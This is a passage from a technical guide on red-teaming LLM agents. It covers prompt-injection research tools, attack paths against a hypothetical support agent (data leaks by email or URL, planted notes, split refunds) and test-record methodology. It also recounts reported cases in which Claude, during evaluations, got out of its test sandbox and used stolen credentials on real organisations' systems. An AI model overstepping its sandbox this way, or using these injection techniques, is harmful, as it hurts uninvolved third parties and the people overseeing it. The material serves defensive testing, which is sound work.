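Running an agent doesn't always find more vulnerabilities than reading its code. Agent Audit found three real vulnerabilities in Aider without running anything. AgentFuzz identified 171 call chains in Aider leading to 44 sensitive operations, but none of the 30 messages it wrote reached any of those operations.

The counting method also favours AgentLens. A vulnerability counted only if it led to a violation when the agent ran. AgentLens writes a tailored attack for every path it reports, while Agent Audit's reports come without attacks. A fair comparison would need equally careful attacks for each Agent Audit report, because a real vulnerability can go uncounted if the attack used to test it is weak.

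Lv and colleagues' example of a false finding is a dummy key in a test file, which Agent Audit reported as a real credential. A careful person could have corrected this by reading the file, so the example shows that Agent Audit misclassifies some file contents, rather than that reading can't settle whether a finding is real.

However, one of the vulnerabilities AgentLens found could be confirmed without running a model. It is among the 12 of 44 that have received a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, and it concerns how Roo-Code logs a user in through another service. After the login, the other service sends a temporary code back to Roo-Code over an unencrypted connection. The AgentLens paper's table lists this case as having "no injected payload", and the attacker only needs to be able to watch the traffic. A reviewer could confirm that the connection is unencrypted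 by checking the address in the source code.

AgentLens itself relies on weaknesses found by reading code, and it confirmed fewer vulnerabilities in Aider when the researchers removed the marked weaknesses from its graph. So until a finding from the code is tested, it should not be counted as a successful attack or dismissed as a false alarm.

### A larger collection and a weaker defence

Developers also use successful attacks to retrain a model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a tool that finds more attacks produces a stronger defence. It used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it when one works. *PISmith* (2026) had reported that RL-Hammer does less well on difficult tests, so PISmith looked like the better attacker.

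Both tools attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then used two methods to retrain separate copies of the model on each collection. In *reward training*, the model earned a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. In *imitation*, it learned to respond to attacks by repeating what it had done when no attack was present.

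They tested every copy on 40 new tasks, using three kinds of attack absent from its training, and reported the success rate of the most successful attack. They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with their own attack tool, PIPETTE-Red.

| Model | Attack tool | Working attacks collected | Highest success rate after reward training | Highest success rate after imitation |
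|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE-Red | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE-Red | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave a weaker defence than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the largest gap, 47.5% against 27.5%, is 19 hijacked tasks against 11 out of 40. If the two copies were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in ten. The other three comparisons differ by only one or two tasks. Zorz adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected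 Qwen model, so the rates describe known weak spots, not ordinary work.

The study is decent evidence that collecting more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence. It is poor evidence that more attacks make a defence worse, because PIPETTE-Red collected the most attacks and produced the strongest defence every time.

### The same trick in different words

He and colleagues think the larger collection helped less because it contained so many near-duplicates. Rewarding a tool for each success does little to push it toward new tricks once it has one that works. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, so RL-Hammer could score well by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith also encourages variety less once enough attacks succeed.

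To measure variety of technique instead, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turned each description into a list of numbers, **x**, and looked for a small set of shared techniques that could be combined to reproduce the descriptions. With those techniques as the columns of a table **D**, a new attack's mixture of techniques is the list **g** that minimises

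½‖**x** − **Dg**‖² + λ‖**g**‖₁.

The first term is the error in reconstructing the description from known techniques. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in **g**, a penalty that pushes most of them to zero and leaves only a few techniques to explain each attack. λ sets the strength of this penalty. Another language model then grades how well those techniques account for the attack, and the researchers convert its grade into a score *S* between 0 and 1.

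PIPETTE-Red receives a bonus of 1 − *S* for each successful attack and nothing for a failed one. A reworded copy of an earlier attack has an *S* near 1, so it adds almost no bonus.

He and colleagues also used the score to see how well each tool's collection explained a set of outside attacks. For the Qwen model, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stopped improving early in training, and PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. These results fit the researchers' explanation, but all the outside attacks imitate chat formatting, so the score covers only one family of techniques. Nobody has compared the grades with human judgements. The three collections also differ in size and in how the tools sampled them, and the researchers don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause of the weaker defence.

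### Counting by technique and path

Suppose the support agent's testers report 60 successful tickets. Sorting them by technique and by path might give this:

| Technique | Data leaves by email (H1) | Data leaves in a URL (H2) | False note causes a refund (H3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket claims the agent's original task is finished | 46 | 9 | 0 |
| The ticket presents the attacker's task as the shop's own paperwork | 3 | 0 | 2 |

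The 60 successes amount to four different findings. A check in the lookup code would stop 58 of them, which are all the tickets in the H1 and H2 columns. The other two show that H3 is true, and readers would easily miss them in a summary that gave only the total.

The rows matter if the shop retrains the model instead. Training it to resist the first technique might stop as many as 55 of the tickets, but a stranger could still get customer data by email using the second. Testers need both counts to predict what a repair will do, because code repairs tend to close a path to every technique, while training tends to weaken a technique on every path. They can also use the empty cells to choose what to try next.

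The same sorting helps with published totals. Three of the Roo-Code CVEs describe an agent that treated untrusted text as instructions: comments in retrieved code, a project's documentation and replies from an outside tool server. These are variations on one technique, but each path may need its own fix. Aider and MetaGPT each have a CVE for the same technique, in which a false coding standard led the agent to write unsafe database code.

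Two testers may disagree about whether two attacks use the same technique. They are less likely to disagree about whether the attacks use the same path, because the source and the sink appear in the trace. The testers should also keep the raw number of attempts and successes, which they need to calculate the attack success rate.

### Flaws that nobody knew of

AgentXploit's 71.8% and AgentLens's 75% are both shares of *known* flaws, which may be easier to find than those nobody has found yet. Both studies also kept only flaws that the researchers could reproduce, which probably made the samples easier still. A flaw that appears only after weeks of use, or only when two requests arrive together, would be less likely to be included.

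AgentLens discovered 44 vulnerabilities in the five agents in its main test, but Lv and colleagues say they can't establish how many remain undiscovered. The 44 discoveries are compatible with very different totals. If the program finds three-quarters of all flaws, as it did with the known ones in OpenClaw, the five agents would have about 59 flaws and it would have missed 15. If it finds only a quarter of the flaws that nobody has reported, the total would be 176 and it would have missed 132.

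He and colleagues face a similar problem with repairs. They collected attacks on the original model and retrained it once, and they note that a single pass can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the retrained model. A team that retrains its agent would therefore need to search for new attacks as well as replaying the old ones.

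## Writing and carrying out the test plan

The ranking sets the order of the tests, but not who will run each one, on which version of the agent, or what result would settle the hypothesis. The testers write these down in a *test record* for each hypothesis. The record contains the hypothesis, the method (reading or run), the exact versions under test, the set-up, the verifier, the number of runs, the criteria for each verdict, an owner and a cost. The test plan consists of all the records and a rule for when to stop.

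The testers should fill in everything except the result before they start. If they choose the criteria after seeing the runs, they can usually find a reason to count a leak or to excuse it, for example by arguing that one phone number isn't "account data". A draft European evaluation manual from 1992, which Weissman describes, made specifying a test a separate step before executing it. The manual divided his four stages into five activities: prepare, identify, specify, execute and follow up.

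### Records for H1 and H4

| Field | H1: a ticket leaks account data by email | H4: split refunds avoid approval |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Read the lookup code and the token's permissions, then run the agent | Read the payment code, call it directly, then run the agent |
| Versions | The code, model, standing instructions and filters in use on 1 October; the token's permissions, exported from the live database | The same, plus a written decision that the £100 limit applies to each order |
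| Set-up | An isolated copy of the shop with realistic invented customers; a phone number that appears in one customer's record only; no notes from earlier runs | The same copy; an order for three items at £90 each, with no earlier refunds |
| Verifier | A script that searches the sender's mailbox for the number in any readable form | A script that adds up the unapproved refunds on the order in the payment records |
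| Runs | 50 with the best ticket the testers can write, alternating with 50 control runs | 10, each with three ordinary complaints about the same order |
| Confirmed if | The number arrives in at least five attack runs and no control runs, and the traces show the path in H1 | The unapproved refunds exceed £100 in at least one run |
| Refuted if | In a session that the stranger's ticket opened, the lookup tool refuses a direct request for the test customer's account | The payment code holds the second request, whether the requests arrive in turn or together |
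| Owner | One tester runs it; the accounts team makes any repair | One tester runs it; the payments team makes any repair |
| Cost | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Result | Confirmed by run: 6 of 50 attack runs, 0 of 50 control runs | Confirmed by run: 8 of 10 runs |

Any result that meets neither criterion is inconclusive.

H1 needs control runs because it claims that the ticket's text causes the leak. If the text made no difference, five leaks would all fall among the attack runs about 3% of the time, and four would do so about 6% of the time, so the testers set the threshold at five. With one to four leaks, they would still tell the shop the same day, because the agent has broken a rule, but they would leave open whether the ticket's text was the cause.

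H4 is only that a customer can get the money, however the tickets are worded, so a single overpayment confirms it. The test to refute it includes simultaneous requests, in case two of them are checked against the same total.

### Testing the test environment first

Every run gives the agent a chance to send an email, move money or contact a web server. Before the first run, the testers should try to confirm hypothesis H0, that the agent can contact a real customer, make a real payment or reach somebody else's computer from the test copy.

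Weissman recommended a stand-alone copy mainly to protect the system's own users. An agent can also harm people who have nothing to do with the system.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this happened. Anthropic was giving its model, Claude, exercises in hacking into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, provided the test environment. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

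In six runs, Claude got into the real systems of three organisations. Four of those runs involved a fictional target that shared its name with a real company's website. In those four, Claude took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found them in July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to search its old transcripts. Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

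Anthropic searched 141,006 runs, so about one in 23,500 ended this way. A pilot of a hundred runs would almost certainly have shown no such case. It is better to test the isolation directly, by trying to connect from the test machine to an outside server the testers own. That shows whether a route is open, even if the model would seldom use it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside evaluators to do the following:

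- Check the isolation before every evaluation, and by default allow no outside connection except to the model itself.
- Have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.
- Make sure that the task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for a way around it.
- State the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment.
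- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

Most of this applies to the support agent. The test copy's mail server, payment system and web server can all run inside the isolated network. The advice about instructions is harder to follow because the support agent's standing instructions are part of the system under test, whereas the prompt in a hacking exercise is part of the test equipment. Adding an order not to contact outside addresses might prevent the leak that H2 predicts. The testers should therefore leave the instructions unchanged and rely on the network and the monitor.

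Isolation can also make an attack appear to fail, if the test network blocks a request that the live network would have allowed. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about diagnosing agents' runs, does not count containment by its own experimental setup as a defence by the agent. Before testing H2, the testers should check that a request from the agent's machine can reach their web server.

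The testers can treat H0 as refuted if the network's rules block every route except the one to the model and the testers' own attempts to connect over the blocked routes fail. They still need the monitor, because OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability.

### The order of work

Once the testers have refuted H0, they do the desk checks, which take minutes and can rule out a hypothesis. Next they test any premise that several hypotheses share, and they leave the long runs until last.

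Suppose the shop has paid for 12 hours of testing, not counting set-up and the shorter checks. The desk checks show that the lookup tool returns any account, the payment code never adds up refunds, and the agent's software loads notes from one customer's session into another's. A harmless ticket then gets the agent to fetch a page from the testers' server, which shows that tickets can influence how the agent uses its tools.

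All five hypotheses remain open, but their order changes. The results on notes and steering raise the probability of H3 from 0.3 to about 0.67, if the two premises are independent, so H3's remaining eight hours now come before H5. The payment code doesn't check the returns period either, but the reviewers had expected that, so the probability of H5 hardly changes.

The testers run H4 and H1 and confirm both. They had already spent an hour reading the code for H3, so they have eight hours left. H2 would have been next, but the shop has seen the result for H1 and repairs the lookup tool that afternoon.

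Weissman did not let vendors repair the copy under test, because the tested system would then no longer match the documents. The testers can keep their first copy unchanged and make a second from the repaired system. On the second copy, the lookup tool refuses a direct request for another customer's account. This ten-minute test refutes H1 and H2 for the repaired version and frees the three hours set aside for H2, so the testers can now spend all eight remaining hours on H3.

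Weissman's teams reconsidered their priorities at daily meetings. When one tester reported a confirmed flaw, the others asked whether their areas might have the same flaw and whether they could reuse the test code. A team of two testers could do the same in a few minutes after each result.

The plan also needs time for work other than testing. Weissman's model budget of 24 person-months allots eight to confirming flaws, four to generating hypotheses, two each to generalisation and elimination, and eight to management, training and the final report. In those proportions, a review with 12 hours of testing would take about 36 hours in total.

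### A record that ends without a verdict

| Field | H3: a note causes a refund in another customer's session |
|---|---|
| Method | Read the code that assembles the model's input, then run the agent |
| Versions | As for H1, but with the repaired lookup tool |
| Set-up | One invented customer sends the attacker's ticket; a second later makes an ordinary request; the testers delete all notes between runs |
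| Verifier | A script that checks the payment records for the second customer's order |
| Runs | 60 complete runs of two sessions each; if one produces a refund, 50 further sessions with the same note and 50 without it |
| Confirmed if | A complete run produces a refund, then at least five of the sessions with the note do and none of those without it |
| Refuted if | The code withholds the note from the second customer's session |
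| Owner | One tester runs it; the team that maintains the notes makes any repair |
| Cost | 9 hours |
| Result | Inconclusive: the code loads the note, and the agent saved it in 12 of 60 runs, but no refund followed (95% upper bound on the rate: about 5%) |
| Next step | Load the 12 saved notes into new sessions |

The agent completed the first half of the attack in a fifth of the runs, and nothing in the code prevents the second half, so this result does not count as a pass even though the shop lost no money.

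The details matter because somebody may have to continue the test later. With the full record and the saved notes, they can go straight to the second session instead of starting again, as they would have to if they had only the word "inconclusive".

### When to stop

Weissman gives five criteria for ending a penetration test:

- The team has found a set number of flaws.
- It has spent a set amount of time.
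- It has reached a dummy target without authorisation.
- It has violated the security policy sufficiently.
- The money and resources have run out.

The last is the usual one. The dummy target is surprising, because he argues elsewhere in the same guideline that such targets waste the team's effort. A set number of flaws rewards testers for finding the easy ones. "Sufficiently" also needs a definition. One customer's leaked phone number might be enough to convince the shop's managers, but if the testers had stopped there, nobody would have looked at H3.

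When testing stops because the money has run out, the number of flaws found may be a poor guide to how many remain. Weissman quotes a 1976 study of an IBM operating system by Galie and Linde, who found more than twenty flaws in under ten hours. They kept confirming about one flaw per tester per hour, and only the time available limited the total.

The testers should record when they found each flaw. If they were still confirming one every hour at the end, another day would probably reveal more, and the report should say so. A final day without findings is more encouraging, although the testers may have run out of ideas.

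When the budget runs out, the testers can report the work they did, such as "two testers spent 12 hours on five hypotheses and reached these verdicts", but they can't claim that the agent is secure. Weissman thought testing could at least put a reasonable bound on the knowledge and experience an attacker would need. That bound is weak for the support agent, since a stranger could spend far more than 12 hours attacking it. Weissman also mentioned that several independent teams test some systems, which increases confidence if they find only a few minor flaws.

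### Following up a confirmed flaw

A system with one confirmed flaw often contains others like it. Weissman mentions a coding error in the same IBM system that testers traced to a library macro, a piece of reusable code. The error was repeated everywhere the system's programmers had used the macro.

The testers can look for flaws similar to H1 and H4 by describing each mistake in general terms. In H1, a tool trusted an identifier that the model supplied. The refund tool also takes an order number from the model, so it may refund an order that belongs to someone else. In H4, the code checked each request without considering earlier ones. It may check emails, account lookups and calls to the model the same way, and any of these might cause damage if repeated a thousand times, even if a single one is harmless.

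The test records also help testers combine flaws, which Weissman calls "beading". Each record lists an attack's preconditions, so when testers confirm a flaw, they can check whether the new ability it gives an attacker meets a precondition in another record.

Suppose they have noted three minor flaws in the support agent:

- It tells anyone who asks whether an email address belongs to a customer.
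- The ticket system identifies senders by the "From" line, which is easy to forge.
- The fetch tool accepts any web address.

The first flaw reveals only that somebody shops there. If a stranger forges a customer's address, the agent's reply goes to that customer, so the stranger learns nothing. Fetching a page is harmless if the URL contains no private data. But together, the flaws could defeat the repair to the lookup tool. A stranger finds a customer's address, sends a ticket in that customer's name, and gets the agent to put the account details in a URL. The repaired tool would allow the lookup because the ticket seems to come from the account's owner. This is a new hypothesis, H6. It also shows that H1 and H2 were refuted only on the assumption that strangers cannot pass as customers.

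After a repair, the testers repeat the test that confirmed the flaw. If the repair is in code, they make the direct call again and look for new flaws in the repair. If the shop had only reworded the agent's instructions, they would have to send the ticket again. No leaks in 50 runs would be strong evidence that the ticket now works less often, since a ticket that still worked 12% of the time would fail all 50 times with a probability of only about 0.2%. But the result would apply only to that ticket, and an attacker can write a different one.

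The testers then keep the test as a *regression test* and rerun it after later changes to check that the flaw hasn't returned. After its incidents, Anthropic similarly added a misconfigured hacking exercise, with no solution inside the permitted scope, to its tests of new models. It also says that its earlier checks had given no warning of behaviour this serious, and that finding the most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult.

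Weissman treated a repaired system as a new release that needed tests for every earlier flaw and for any flaws the repairs introduced. He left this regression testing out of his budget because it amounts to a new penetration test, and because vendors usually take longer to make repairs than the original test lasts. He thought testers could reduce the work by concentrating on what the new release had changed, as evaluators had done successfully with the Trusted XENIX operating system.

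Some security experts thought that finding and patching flaws was futile because developers have to design security into a system from the start. Weissman agreed that patching was a poor way to secure a system, since an attacker needs only one flaw the vendor missed, but he replied that most progress comes in small steps. For the support agent, the objection applies more to patches that block one ticket at a time than to a check in the lookup code.

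### Why a fixed set of tests goes out of date

A regression test can only show that an old flaw has returned. Testers wrote its tickets for a particular model, set of tools and the attacks they knew about, and all three change.

| Change | Results in doubt | What the testers should do |
|---|---|---|
| The shop switches models or rewords the instructions | Every rate measured in a run, including H3's zero | Repeat the runs and write new tickets |
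| Somebody edits the lookup tool | The refutations of H1 and H2 | Read the change and repeat the direct call |
| The agent gets a new tool | Any claim that something is impossible, since the tool may offer another way to do it | Add the new access paths and write hypotheses for them |
| Attackers discover a new technique | Inconclusive results, such as H3's | Try the technique on those hypotheses first |

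The tests can also become less useful if the shop repairs the agent against them. If its developers see the 50 saved tickets and adjust the agent's instructions until all 50 fail, the results are no longer much help in predicting whether a new ticket would succeed. To reduce this problem, the testers can write new tickets for each round while keeping the hypothesis, set-up and verifier fixed. They should also withhold some of the tickets from the developers.

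### Traces that someone else can check

Saved traces remain useful after the tickets are out of date. In July, Anthropic could find incidents from April only because it had kept its transcripts. But traces are hard to interpret, and two people may disagree about what the same trace shows.

Ying and colleagues built a program, AgentTriage, that aims to make the interpretation repeatable. Given the same trace, version of the program and policy, it always reaches the same diagnosis, and it uses no language model to do so. It works as follows:

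1. A small adapter for each agent framework records events in a common format. These include incoming content, tool calls and their results.
2. The program matches a call to its result only if both carry the same identifier.
3. It builds a graph from the recorded links between events and picks out the path that leads to the decisive action. It never assumes that one event caused another just because it came first.
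4. It applies a policy that somebody fixed before the run, and cites a recorded event for each claim.
5. If a necessary event is missing, it reports that the outcome is unknown.

The program labels each action as attempted, executed, failed, blocked or unknown. For the support agent, these labels would distinguish a refund that the payment code blocked from one that failed because the payment server was down. Ying and colleagues count a forbidden action that fails as an attempted attack and do not credit the agent with defending against it.

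The program got the whole diagnosis right, including the evidence, in 85.8% of 120 independently adjudicated test cases from five frameworks, 17.5 percentage points better than the best alternative. About 3.6% of its claims lacked support. A replay doesn't correct these errors, because the program repeats wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. A replay also doesn't show that the trace is complete. If the agent did something that the adapter didn't record, the diagnosis will leave it out.

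An outsider can replay a diagnosis to check what happened in October, but would have to repeat the attack to learn how next month's model would respond to the same ticket.

If the shop changes a rule, the testers could use replays to check the old traces against the new rule without running the agent again. For example, they could apply the £100 limit to each customer instead of each order, provided the traces identify the customer. They should report this as a separate analysis because the rule changed after the runs. They might also need their own script to add up each customer's refunds, because AgentTriage's policies cover the kinds of action allowed, limits on their arguments and any confirmation required. Each £90 refund could satisfy all three even if the customer's total exceeds £100.

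### Reporting the verdicts

The report should give every hypothesis one of five verdicts and state the limits of each. For the support agent, the main entries would be these:

| Verdict | Entry | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by construction | The lookup tool returned any customer's account to any session | The version of 1 October, before the repair |
| Confirmed by run | H1, in 6 of 50 runs; H4, in 8 of 10 | The version of 1 October; each rate applies only to the tickets used |
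| Refuted | H1 and H2, because the repaired lookup tool refuses the request | The repaired version; attackers who cannot pass as another customer |
| Inconclusive | H3, with no refunds in 60 runs | The tickets tried; the rate could still be as high as 5% |
| Untested | H5 and H6 | The budget ran out |

H1 appears twice because it was true of one version and false of the next. Leaving out the earlier result would hide that customers' details were at risk until the repair. The shop may also need to search its records for real tickets that exploited the flaw.

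Readers are more likely to overinterpret "refuted" than any other verdict. Someone who saw only "H2: refuted" might conclude that account data can't leave in a URL. The entry covers strangers who send tickets in their own names, but not the forged ticket in H6 or a web page that gets the agent to leak an honest customer's own details.

In the government evaluations that Weissman described, a named official decided whether to operate a system with its remaining flaws, and could require outside safeguards first. The shop's managers face a similar decision about H3. They could pay for more testing, accept the risk, or require a person to approve every refund in a session that loaded a note from another customer. The report should give the cost of each option where the testers know it, and name who decides.

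The full report contains working attacks, so the shop should limit who can read it. Weissman's plan ends with the team returning, destroying or securely storing everything it collected. The shop has to keep the regression tests, but the people who run them don't need the full report.

The untested hypotheses belong near the front of the report, in order of likely harm. H6 came up too late to test, yet it could expose the account of any customer whose email address a stranger can find. A manager who read only the confirmed findings would see that the shop had repaired the lookup tool and might reasonably think the problem was over.
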